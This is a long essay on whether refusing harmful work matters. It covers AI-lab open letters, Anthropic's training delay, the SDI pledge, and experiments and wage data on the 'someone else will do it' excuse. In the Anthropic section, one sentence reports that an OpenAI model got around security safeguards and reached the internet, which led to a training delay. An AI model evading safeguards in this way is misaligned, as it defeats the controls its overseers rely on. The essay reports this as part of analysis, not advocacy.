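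Refusals might also have some influence even when their number is well below any threshold. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks recruits who choose his company for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei (2026), who has an obvious interest in believing it, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that once a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice to show Anthropic that they fit in, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits. Still, a candidate who gives her reasons tells an employer something it can't learn from a silent refusal.

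### Choosing as if for the whole group

Another argument for refusing doesn't depend on a pledge or union. Suppose the 100 engineers have similar training, know the same facts and worry about the same harm. Whether one of them decides to accept or refuse, the others will probably reason the same way and do the same. If they all conclude that they may as well accept, the company will build the system. So each engineer should make the choice she would want all of them to make. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality.

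Glover dismissed the question of what would happen if everyone did the same, but he took the other biologists' willingness as given. If each of them is willing only because he expects the others to be, none of them would be willing if they all stopped expecting it.

One objection is that the engineer's decision is evidence of what others will decide but doesn't cause it. In a prisoner's dilemma, she still does better by applying, no matter what the others do. Defenders of the argument reply that people who all reason this way will reliably end up with a result they all dislike. Decision theorists haven't settled this dispute.

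For military work, a simpler and stronger objection is that the replacements may not reason alike. Suppose 88 of the other 99 engineers think exactly as she does and 11 think the work is patriotic. If all 89 like-minded engineers refuse, the company can still fill its team from the 11. The argument works only if at most nine engineers think the work is patriotic, and the survey suggests that dozens would. Employers also fill posts with people who have said yes, so the replacement is likely to be someone who reasons differently.

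Safety researchers are a better case for group reasoning, since they belong to a small field and many of them have read the same career advice. If 200 careful researchers each join a frontier AI company to keep out someone careless, some of them are taking jobs that others in the group would have taken. A researcher who finds that reason convincing should ask how many others are acting on it, and whether he would want all of them to join.

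### The pledge to refuse "Star Wars" money

The largest test of a pledge among scientists concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983 and critics called "Star Wars". In spring 1985, SDI's science office began recruiting academics and received about 3,000 inquiries. Around the same time, faculty at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge to refuse SDI funding.

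By October 1985, the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). At Princeton, 75% of the physics faculty and 60% of the mathematicians had signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. According to a September 1986 item reprinted in Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*, 57% of professors in the top 20 physics departments had signed.

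These numbers are remarkable, but they were far too small to deprive the programme of scientists. An SDI official told Physics Today that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering communities had signed, and that very little SDI research was basic research, the kind that university physicists mostly do. He had a motive to play the pledge down, but funding trends support his account. Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* reported in the same month that SDI and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics research.

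Physicists could also oppose SDI without refusing to work on it. The Union of Concerned Scientists commissioned interviews with 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They opposed deploying such a system by 62% to 23%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Because the sample was random, the survey is a better guide than the petitions to how many physicists would have replaced the signers.

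But the signers also hoped to persuade the public and Congress to oppose the programme. In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS), they said that individual researchers who took part would lend the programme their institution's name and give it legitimacy when it was seeking more support in Congress. A less famous physicist could do a Nobel laureate's share of the research but couldn't lend the programme the laureate's reputation. For this purpose, the signers didn't need to outnumber the scientists willing to take part, and they made it hard to claim that scientists were united behind SDI. Their effect on Congress is difficult to separate from that of the other petitions and polls of the time.

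What people risked by refusing also varied. A professor who turned down SDI money kept his post and could apply for other grants. Scientists at industrial and national laboratories had little control over who funded their work, so a pledge to refuse SDI money might have amounted to a promise to resign. They wrote to Congress instead. Graduates who wanted to avoid military work complained that they couldn't find jobs. A senior Pentagon official had told senators that he was not much interested in funding people who openly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research. If other officials did the same, a professor who refused SDI money could lose other Pentagon funding too.

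At a physics meeting in April 1986, Charles Schwartz of Berkeley proposed a worldwide strike in which physicists would gradually withdraw from all work that contributed to the arms race. Physics Today described the audience's response as friendly tolerance. Some critics of SDI objected even to the pledge to boycott it. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the signers' concern about SDI's goals but urged extreme caution about putting pressure on colleagues. His objection is a problem for anyone organising a boycott, because in a prisoner's dilemma that pressure is what would keep participants from defecting.

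### Two letters by AI employees in 2026

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", in support of Anthropic in its dispute with the Department of War. They urged their companies' leaders to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signers. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and by 10 March Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900.

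The signers described an assurance game between companies. They accused the department of dividing the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). But the letter could show only where employees stood. An executive at Google still didn't know what OpenAI's executives would sign, and the employees had not said they would stop work if their leaders agreed to the department's terms.

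In April, when Google was reportedly close to a deal, more than 560 of its employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They warned that harmful uses could otherwise occur without employees' knowledge, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Google was nevertheless among the eight companies whose agreements the department announced on 1 May.

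The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July. The signers wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow AI development alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the automation of AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. That made the letter much easier to sign than a promise to refuse work.

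*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted on the first day, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). An early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. If they had all quit, each company would have kept more than 90% of its staff. But the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who are senior enough to help decide how fast their companies move. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

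Some signers said they signed because of what other people would learn from it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, thought coordination would become possible once people in the US, China and the different companies could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

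Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance game equally well. The two games differ in what a company would do if it knew that all its rivals had slowed. Many signers wrote as if their companies would slow too. If so, the companies mainly need a way to check on one another. If some would try to pull ahead, they need rules with penalties. Experts told Nolan that the companies want a neutral, government-backed arrangement to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules, which would help in either game.

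A conditional agreement between companies would resemble a conditional signature. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have companies pause together if tests found dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. However, companies can't simply sign such an agreement, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to do. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

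### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic, without waiting for its rivals, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In a paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

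Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 1 December 2026). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Some of the lost work is replaced inside Anthropic, where other research continues during the delay, so the estimate doesn't mean that rivals replace all but two or three days of it. The estimate also doesn't measure whether the six weeks make the next model safer, in which case the delay may be more useful than the figure suggests.

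Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. He estimates that if this practice continued while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. Lifland considers even that too little, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which the US could not manage without China.

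An assurance game also requires rivals to see that a company has really slowed down. One reader of the announcement asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and was calling a normal gap between runs a pause. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. Amodei's answer is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has begun to do. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of its models got around security safeguards and reached the internet. The two delays are therefore not evidence that either company was responding to the other.

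Roger Dearnaley, another reader, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop completely while others continue. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. This is "better me than someone worse" applied to a company, and it assumes that rivals wouldn't slow down if Anthropic stopped. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 95%, stopping first would be better than continuing if the rivals were more than 57% likely to follow. Mowshowitz's criticism is that Anthropic itself affects that likelihood, because its race towards more powerful AI leads other companies to race as well.

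## Laboratory experiments on "if I don't do it, someone else will"

An engineer who expects someone else to take a job may conclude that refusing it is pointless, but a model can't show how many people reason this way. To find out, economists have offered people money to cause a real harm and varied whether someone else could cause it instead. They use the term "replacement excuse" for justifying a selfish act with "if I don't do it, someone else will." If more people take the money when others could do the harm anyway, the excuse probably influenced their choice rather than only justifying it afterwards.

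### Money or a mouse

Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran the best-known of these experiments, *Morals and Markets* (2013). Participants could save a healthy mouse, or take €10 and have the experimenters gas it. Among people who decided alone, 45.9% were willing to kill the mouse. In a market, where a mouse died whenever a buyer and a seller made a deal, the figure was 75.9%, according to *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024).

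Economists still dispute what caused the difference, because people who decided alone chose once, while traders chose repeatedly. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main result, but after running further treatments they attributed the difference to repetition, not to the market. Ziegler and colleagues then ran an experiment with charitable donations instead of mice, in which one group made individual choices as often as other groups traded. They still found that a market made people somewhat more selfish.

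Whatever the cause, the 2013 market gave people little chance to use the replacement excuse, because each person could trade only once. In a market with nine sellers and seven buyers, for example, a seller who walks away is easy to replace, but a buyer who walks away leaves only six possible deals, since nobody else can buy twice. In markets like this, at least one person in every trading pair could have saved a mouse by refusing.

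### A group in which one person is enough

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the excuse more directly. They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates. Alone, 124 of them chose between the same €10 and the life of one mouse. The other 128 chose in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake in each group. Members chose privately and at the same time. Anyone who chose the money received €10 whatever the others did, but if even one member chose it, all eight mice died.

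Under this rule, a member who refuses saves the mice only if the other seven refuse too. If each refuses 54% of the time, as people did when they decided alone, the chance that all seven refuse is about 1.3%. A member who expects this may as well take the money, and if others expect her to reason that way, they have even less reason to refuse.

In the groups, 58.6% of people chose to kill, compared with 46.0% of those who decided alone. If the rule had no effect, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in 25. Every mouse in every group died, but this is weak evidence of how people reasoned, because more than 99% of the groups would have contained at least one person who took the money even if their members had behaved like people deciding alone.

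The effect on individuals may be larger than 12.6 percentage points, because killing eight mice is worse than killing one. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% of participants would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. If so, most participants were in something like an assurance game and would have refused if they had been sure that everyone else would. But slightly more than half of random groups of eight would have contained at least one person from that 8.9%. The estimate assumes that people's reluctance to kill is unrelated to their beliefs about the rest of the group, which is doubtful if people adjust those beliefs to suit their choices.

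Participants learned afterwards that all the mice were surplus animals that a laboratory would otherwise have gassed. Someone who had decided alone and killed her mouse might then have said that it would have died anyway. It would have died if the experiment had never taken place, but it would have lived if she had refused the money. A worker who says that the harm would happen anyway should likewise compare it with what would happen if she refused the job, not with what would have happened if nobody had offered it to her.

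### What participants believed about their influence

After choosing, group members estimated the chance that all seven others had refused, which is the chance that their own choice decided the outcome. The average estimate was 24.4%, according to Falk and Szech's earlier paper on the same experiment, *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes* (2013). Because 58.6% of members took the money, the true chance was about 0.2%.

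Participants were much better at guessing how many of the others had taken the money. They seem to have gone wrong in working out what that number implied. If each of seven people has an even chance of taking the money, the chance that none of them does is below 1%. Participants therefore had a stronger factual basis for the replacement excuse than they realised. They did not exaggerate how little their refusal could achieve, as people who want the money might be expected to.

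About 91% of the people who chose to kill for the money put their chance of being pivotal at 20% or less, compared with 40% of those who refused. This fits the idea that people take the money because they think refusing is pointless. But participants gave their estimates after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons, as Falk and Szech acknowledge.

To check for this, Falk and colleagues asked 87 spectators, who had nothing to gain, to estimate the same chance in a later version of the experiment. Their average estimate was about the same as the participants'. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the averages could also match if people who took the money guessed too low and people who refused guessed too high.

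In a small additional test with 64 people, the mice died only if at least three members took the money. The share who took it fell to 53.1%, which was between the other two results but not significantly different from either. At that rate, a member's true chance of being pivotal was about 13%, far higher than under the original rule, but members' average estimate of that chance rose only to 32.5%. People seem to respond to a rough sense of whether they matter, so an employer could probably make staff feel replaceable, or irreplaceable, without changing how easily it could replace them.

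Of the 28 group members who put their chance of being pivotal at exactly zero, five still turned down the €10, a small sum. They may have misunderstood the question, or they may have agreed with Solzhenitsyn that one should take no part in a wrong even if it will happen anyway.

Some people seem to prefer not to be fully responsible. In an earlier version of the group study, Falk and Szech (2016) also let individuals choose the probability that a mouse would die and paid them €20 times that probability. More than 30% chose a probability between 0 and 100%. They took longer to decide, which Falk and Szech interpret as a sign of moral conflict, though some may simply have been compromising between the money and the mouse's life. If that interpretation is right, uneasy engineers may be drawn to large teams and to components whose final use is unclear, in which case they would have partly chosen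 the circumstances that give them an excuse.

### Learning what the others did

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 481 people and a charity for children with cancer. Each participant could keep €10 or let €15 go to the charity. In a group of eight, €120 went to the charity only if nobody kept the €10. Some groups chose simultaneously, while in others members chose one after another and knew the earlier choices. The experimenters then surprised most participants with a second round, after group members had learned whether their group had lost its donation.

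| Share who kept the money | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 39.7% | about 40% |
| Group, choosing simultaneously | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Group, choosing in turn | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| First person to choose in turn | 43.3% | 76.7% |

The results from the simultaneous groups confirm the finding from the experiment with mice. In the second round, people became more selfish after seeing a donation fail, whereas people deciding alone hardly changed. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increase in selfishness.

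In the first round, people who chose first in a sequence behaved much like people who decided alone. They may have hoped to set an example, or not wanted to be the one who destroyed the donation. On average, they estimated a 31% chance that everyone after them would give, but the donation survived in only two of the 17 groups in which the first person gave. In the second round, most of the people who went first took the money.

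Once someone in a sequence had taken the money, the donation was lost, and only eight of the 153 people who knew this gave up their €10. The rest are hard to blame, since nothing they did could have brought the donation back. A worker deciding whether to turn down a job is rarely in their position, because the harm has not yet happened and she can only predict that someone else will do the work.

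The group rule also differs from a job in that a member who refuses doesn't free a place for anyone, and the others get their €10 whether she refuses or not. This is closer to the two gunmen who each fire a fatal shot than to an employer who calls the next candidate. The experiment therefore tests the general claim "my refusal changes nothing", and tests replacement in the strict sense only indirectly.

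### Markets in which nobody can stop a trade

Ziegler and colleagues created a market in which traders could really be replaced. Five buyers and five sellers traded units of an imaginary good, and each unit traded cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. The buyer and seller had up to €3.80 to split in the first deals but only €0.20 in the last, so the last pairs cancelled a donation for a few cents each.

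The experimenters varied how much each person could trade. In one market everyone could trade a single unit, and in another everyone could trade three. In both, a person who stopped trading left some units unsold. A third market had 15 units, like the second, but any buyer or seller could trade all of them. In that market, holding back did not change the number of units sold as long as one other person on the same side was willing to trade.

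In the third market, 83% of participants tried to trade the units that brought tiny gains, compared with 16% in the single-unit market and 32% in the three-unit market. Total trade was statistically indistinguishable from what economists would predict if nobody cared about the vaccines.

This might have happened even if nobody had used the replacement excuse. If a few people don't care about vaccines and can trade as much as they like, they will make every deal that the others turn down. Ziegler and colleagues call this market selection. Market selection would have produced the same total, but it can't easily explain why 83% of participants tried to join in.

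To test the two explanations further, the experimenters first measured how much money each person wanted for cancelling a donation. They then formed some markets entirely from people near the middle of the range, and told them so. These markets had few unusually selfish traders to take over the trade, yet donations fell just as much. In other markets, participants estimated how many others would try to trade the next unit. They felt more replaceable when everyone could trade without limit, and those who felt more replaceable traded more.

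The most informative test changed people's beliefs directly. Before the thirteenth unit, some participants saw figures from an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 traders had been active at that point, and others saw figures from a session in which none had. Those who saw the higher number traded more. Because the experimenters decided who saw which number, participants' own selfishness can't explain the difference, though it might explain the result of the mouse experiment.

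This is good evidence that expecting others to act makes people more willing to cause harm, but it doesn't fully isolate the replacement excuse. A person who learns that 8.5 traders were active learns both that someone will probably replace her and that trading is normal, so she may be copying the others. The difference matters for engineers because, if they are copying, news that many colleagues have refused could influence them even when the company can still fill every post.

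### Does a social norm stop the excuse?

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023), the experimenters offered participants a selfish option and varied whether another participant could take it if the first declined. This is closer to a job offer than the group experiments are, because someone else can take what the first person turns down.

Bartling and Özdemir described their findings more cautiously in the published version of their paper than in the working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017). The working paper's abstract describes "a clear pattern" in which participants did not use the excuse when there was a social norm that the selfish action was immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so instead. In the published abstract, Bartling and Özdemir write only that the data are "consistent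 with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the effect of the excuse.

The cautious wording is easier to defend. An experiment that finds no effect where there is a norm may have missed a small effect. If people use the excuse in one setting but not in another, the reason may be the norm or some other difference between the settings.

The firm version also conflicts with what Ziegler and colleagues found. Of their 1,022 participants, 841 rated it socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF. Participants thought trading slightly less inappropriate than the same choice made alone, but they disapproved of it about equally in all three markets. Even so, most participants in the unlimited market broke this norm. Falk and colleagues did not measure norms, but most people would presumably disapprove of taking money from children with cancer, and the excuse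 still worked in their experiment.

One way to reconcile the findings is to separate what people approve of from what they see others do. The traders watched one another make deals, unit after unit, for four rounds. People may follow a norm in a single private choice, when they can still assume that others respect it, but abandon it once they see that others don't. The charity experiment fits this account, since people who chose first in a sequence were no more selfish than people who chose alone until they had seen a round fail. The certainty of being replaced may also matter, because it is easier to respect a norm when someone else might take the money than when someone almost certainly will.

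Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, studied this conflict in a survey experiment with 2,414 people in Germany. Participants chose between a cheaper product and one that caused less carbon dioxide, such as a cheaper flight or a lower-emission train from Munich to Paris. For a fifth of participants, the experimenters carried out one choice by either paying the participant the money saved or paying for an equivalent cut in emissions. One group read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat.

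In preliminary results, that sentence raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points compared with a group that read nothing. A similar sentence raised the share choosing an ordinary cotton shirt over an organic one by 5.4 points, though the evidence for this is weaker. It had no clear effect on the choice between apples from New Zealand and Germany. A different excuse, that the seat might stay empty or the product might be thrown away, had about twice the effect on flights and shirts. People seem to accept several kinds of excuse, including two that contradict each other.

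Danzer and Holzmann also found that an excuse can change the norm itself. After reading the replacement sentences, people rated buying the ordinary shirt and the New Zealand apples as more socially acceptable. But norms and behaviour matched poorly. People became more approving of buying the apples but did not buy more of them. They chose the flight more often without becoming clearly more approving of it, though they did expect more of the other participants to fly. This again suggests that beliefs about what others do affect behaviour more than beliefs about what is right.

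The same may be true of AI work. Machine-learning researchers who were surveyed objected far more to work on lethal autonomous weapons than to work on military logistics. If a clear norm were enough to stop people from using the excuse that someone else will do it, engineers would use it for logistics software and hardly ever for weapons. The UNICEF markets suggest that disapproval might not keep engineers from using the excuse for weapons work for long once they see their colleagues taking such work.

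They may also draw the wrong conclusion about those colleagues. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020), in the working-paper version of *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, report that people who had traded in the multi-unit markets became too pessimistic about how much the others cared. They saw nearly everyone trade and didn't allow for how many traded only because they felt replaceable. An engineer who sees a full team on a targeting project could make the same mistake about its members, and they could make it about her.

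### From a ten-euro choice to a job

The experiments show that some people act more selfishly when they think refusing is pointless, but not that they are wrong to do so. In the mouse groups, the people who took the money were nearly always correct that the mice would die anyway. But Falk and colleagues estimate that the average participant would have felt the deaths of eight mice as a loss worth about €71, far more than the €10 on offer. By the participants' own values, most would have been better off if everyone had refused. This is a collective action problem, and identifying it as one doesn't settle what one person should do when she can't change the others' choices.

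A refusal can also fail because someone else steps in, even if nobody has used that as an excuse. Holzmann's dissertation, *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (2026), compared a market with one consumer to a market shared by two, where each purchase caused carbon emissions. Total emissions were higher with two consumers. The increase was better explained by one consumer buying what the other had left than by people changing their behaviour because they expected to be replaced.

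Abellan's *If I don't buy it, someone else will* describes an experiment, planned for 2024, that would resemble hiring more closely. One, two or four potential buyers are offered a product that harms a third party. Each gets the chance to buy only if everyone before them has declined, much as a job offer passes from one candidate to the next.

Even that design leaves out most of what matters in a career. In all these experiments, the replacement causes the same harm the person who refuses would have caused, so participants cannot argue "better me than someone worse". They also cannot take the money and then try to change the project from inside. The harm follows immediately from a single choice or a few short rounds, whereas an engineer's choice lasts for years and she can reconsider it.

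It is also unclear whether a job would make the excuse more or less tempting. The mouse experimenters handed out payments in sealed envelopes, so nobody knew who had chosen what. An engineer's friends and future employers will know where she worked, which may make her more reluctant. But she has a salary at stake instead of €10, and in the charity groups a single disappointing round made people more selfish. The participants were mostly students or members of the public making choices about mice, donations and shopping, and none of them had skills that would have made them hard to replace.

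## Pay and hiring data: how hard these workers are to replace

In the laboratory, experimenters decided how easily one participant could replace another. Employers have to find and pay replacement workers themselves, so the pay they offer is evidence of how hard those workers are to find. If refusals cost employers nothing, work that many people consider immoral should pay no more than similar work that nobody minds.

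Suppose a company needs 100 engineers for a targeting system. If 120 qualified people have no objection to the work, it can fill the team at the usual salary, however many others refuse. If only 80 have no objection, it has to offer enough extra to attract 20 people who object, and it will probably have to pay the other 80 the same. The premium in the second case shows that too few qualified people were willing to do the work at the usual salary. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith explained the "exorbitant rewards" of opera singers and dancers partly by the disrepute of their profession. He expected their pay to fall if public opinion changed, because more people would apply.

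### Pay in jobs that people consider immoral

The economist Robert Frank asked Cornell students about to graduate to choose between writing ads for an American Cancer Society campaign to discourage teenagers from smoking and writing ads for a tobacco industry campaign to encourage them. At equal pay, almost 90% chose the Cancer Society, and on average the students wanted over 80% more pay to switch, as Frank recalls in *The Incalculable Value of Finding a Job You Love*. But a tobacco company wouldn't have to pay nearly that much more, because it needs only a few copywriters and about one student in ten would have taken the job at equal pay.

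Frank's 1996 study used real salaries. Nyborg's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?* describes a 2004 version. Frank combined a survey of Cornell graduates' jobs and pay with university records of their courses and grades, and with another survey that rated jobs and employers for social responsibility. Among graduates of the same sex with similar courses and grades, those whose jobs were rated more socially responsible earned substantially less. Nyborg also reports a Norwegian study of more than 100,000 employees, which found that firms with a better reputation for responsibility paid less. The difference came almost entirely from men's wages, which is hard to explain if conscience is the cause.

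Benedict, McClough and McClough (2006), in *The price of morals*, objected that the recent graduates Frank studied had had little time to weigh salary against moral satisfaction, so they studied 440 business economists instead. Those in for-profit sectors earned 38% more on average than those in government, universities and other non-profit sectors. After adjusting for the kinds of people who choose each sector, Benedict and colleagues put the gap at almost 150%. Because the adjustment roughly quadrupled the estimate, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

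More careful evidence comes from Switzerland. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) compared people's ratings of how moral or immoral various industries were with wages from a national survey. The researchers expected weapons, tobacco and lending, among others, to be rated immoral. After controlling for age, experience, managerial duties and other characteristics, hourly pay was 14.8% higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality, which is roughly the gap between an average industry and a clearly disliked one. Because the researchers had picked those industries themselves, they repeated the exercise with a list from assistants who didn't know the research question. The premium fell to 7.4% with students' ratings and 9.1% with ratings from a representative sample.

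If workers' reluctance caused the whole 9.1% pay premium, and employers' demand for labour had an elasticity of one, a disliked industry would employ roughly 9% fewer people than if nobody minded the work. But part of the premium could have other causes. The work may be unpleasant, dangerous or insecure, and the workers may have skills that surveys don't measure. Banks may also pay well for reasons unrelated to conscience.

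An experiment can rule out such explanations by offering people the same job and changing only what they know about the employer, as Vanessa Burbano did in online labour marketplaces. According to Columbia Business School, workers in one of her experiments asked for 44% less pay after learning about the employer's social responsibility. Differences in danger or difficulty can't explain that, although applicants may also have expected a responsible employer to treat them better.

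Some companies see people's reluctance to work for them as a problem. Schneider and colleagues note that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris have told shareholders or regulators that their image makes recruitment difficult. They also note that Facebook struggled to attract top candidates after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over its users' data.

### Two laboratory job markets

Schneider and colleagues also created job markets in which the work differed only morally. In the first, 240 participants competed for jobs advising a "client" which of ten options to choose. The neutral job was to recommend an option that earned the client money and added a malaria treatment to a UNICEF donation. The immoral job was to recommend the one option that earned the client nothing and removed a treatment, and to state in writing that it would save the most children. After every round, participants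 saw photographs of everyone in their market and learned who had taken the work.

Pay for the neutral work settled near 2.90 Swiss francs a job. The immoral work paid 2.58 francs more on average, and the gap grew over 15 rounds, even though people who refused could see others being paid to do it. Markets for neutral work settled at six jobs a round, while those for immoral work averaged fewer than four. The simulated employers hired fewer people when pay rose, so refusals prevented some of the harm.

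The second market was much closer to the situation the replaceability argument describes. Every round had exactly four jobs, and simulated workers took any that people wouldn't do for less than 15 francs. The immoral job was to send Americans a false statement that played down gun deaths among children, and to move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. A person who took this job could give up 0.20 francs to move less money, which the simulated workers never did. Someone who cared only about results therefore had a reason to take the job and limit the damage.

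Many participants still avoided the immoral work, even though it paid about 0.50 francs more than the neutral work, which paid little more than 0.50 francs. One person walked out and gave up substantial earnings, despite knowing that this wouldn't change the donations.

This result complicates the test, because refusals in the second market cost employers money but couldn't reduce the number of jobs done. A pay premium shows that reluctance makes workers more expensive, but whether it also reduces the amount of harmful work depends on how much employers cut back when wages rise.

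### Who accepts the money

The people who accept an employer's pay premium may differ from those who refuse it. Before each market, Schneider and colleagues had participants play a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, at the expense of another person and a charity. The researchers classed those who lied only in their own favour as less concerned about morality.

| | Less concerned | More concerned |
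|---|---|---|
| Sought the immoral job, first market | 90.6% | 61.6% |
| Sought the immoral job, second market | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Gave up pay to do less harm or more good once hired, second market | 16.0% | 40.0% |

The last row supports "better me than someone worse", but the benefit is modest. Moving less money reduced the damage from one job by a third. At these rates, a more concerned worker would do only about 8% less harm than a less concerned one. (The figures combine the immoral job with a moral version that moved money the other way.)

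Schneider and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people hired for the immoral job gave up pay to limit the damage in about 34% of cases, while people hired for the moral version gave up pay to do extra good in 17%. Higher wages may have made the sacrifice easier to afford, or people may have wanted to make up for taking the job. Either way, an engineer can't assume that a replacement who came for the money will do nothing to limit the harm.

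A lying game also can't distinguish people who don't care whether their work is harmful from people who don't think it is. Many of the students Abdalla and colleagues surveyed had no objection to military work. A candidate who believes a targeting system will protect soldiers and spare bystanders may build it with great care.

Others take such jobs because they need work. Most of the surveyed students ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues, and one was willing to "take an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. When work is that scarce, the pay premium could nearly disappear even if nobody's moral views changed.

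### Leading AI researchers

Companies' offers to leading AI researchers are much larger than any of these premiums. In July 2025, Meta was reported to be offering signing payments of up to $100 million for its new superintelligence laboratory. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), an essay on who sets AI salaries, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann both confirmed that Meta was making offers. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay.

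Annual packages for elite specialists in China have reached 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). The Chinese technology publication 智能涌现 reports in *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* that a few people at each company earn more than 100 million yuan. The article quotes a headhunter who thinks only about 200 people in the country can lead the pretraining of a large model. These people have learned from failed experiments which training methods don't work. One full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, so a company can save money by hiring someone who already has that knowledge.

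Money alone doesn't always attract such people. Matt Ward, head of recruiting at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes looking for the 50 people in the world who can do a particular job well and pursuing them persistently. In IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026), he says Cursor sometimes holds daily meetings about a single candidate, and that it bought an unusual stringed instrument for one candidate, a trained violinist. An employer that goes to this much trouble probably doesn't have an equally good person waiting.

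High pay hasn't stopped researchers from leaving, either. 宁明亮Seerning cites counts by People in AI in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Meta replaced almost all of those who left in number, though the new hires may have been less skilled or known less about its models. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and the median researcher had been there for only 0.8 years. Growth alone could explain that short tenure. If the growth took one year, at least 60% of the staff had joined within that year, so the median would have been below one year even if nobody had left.

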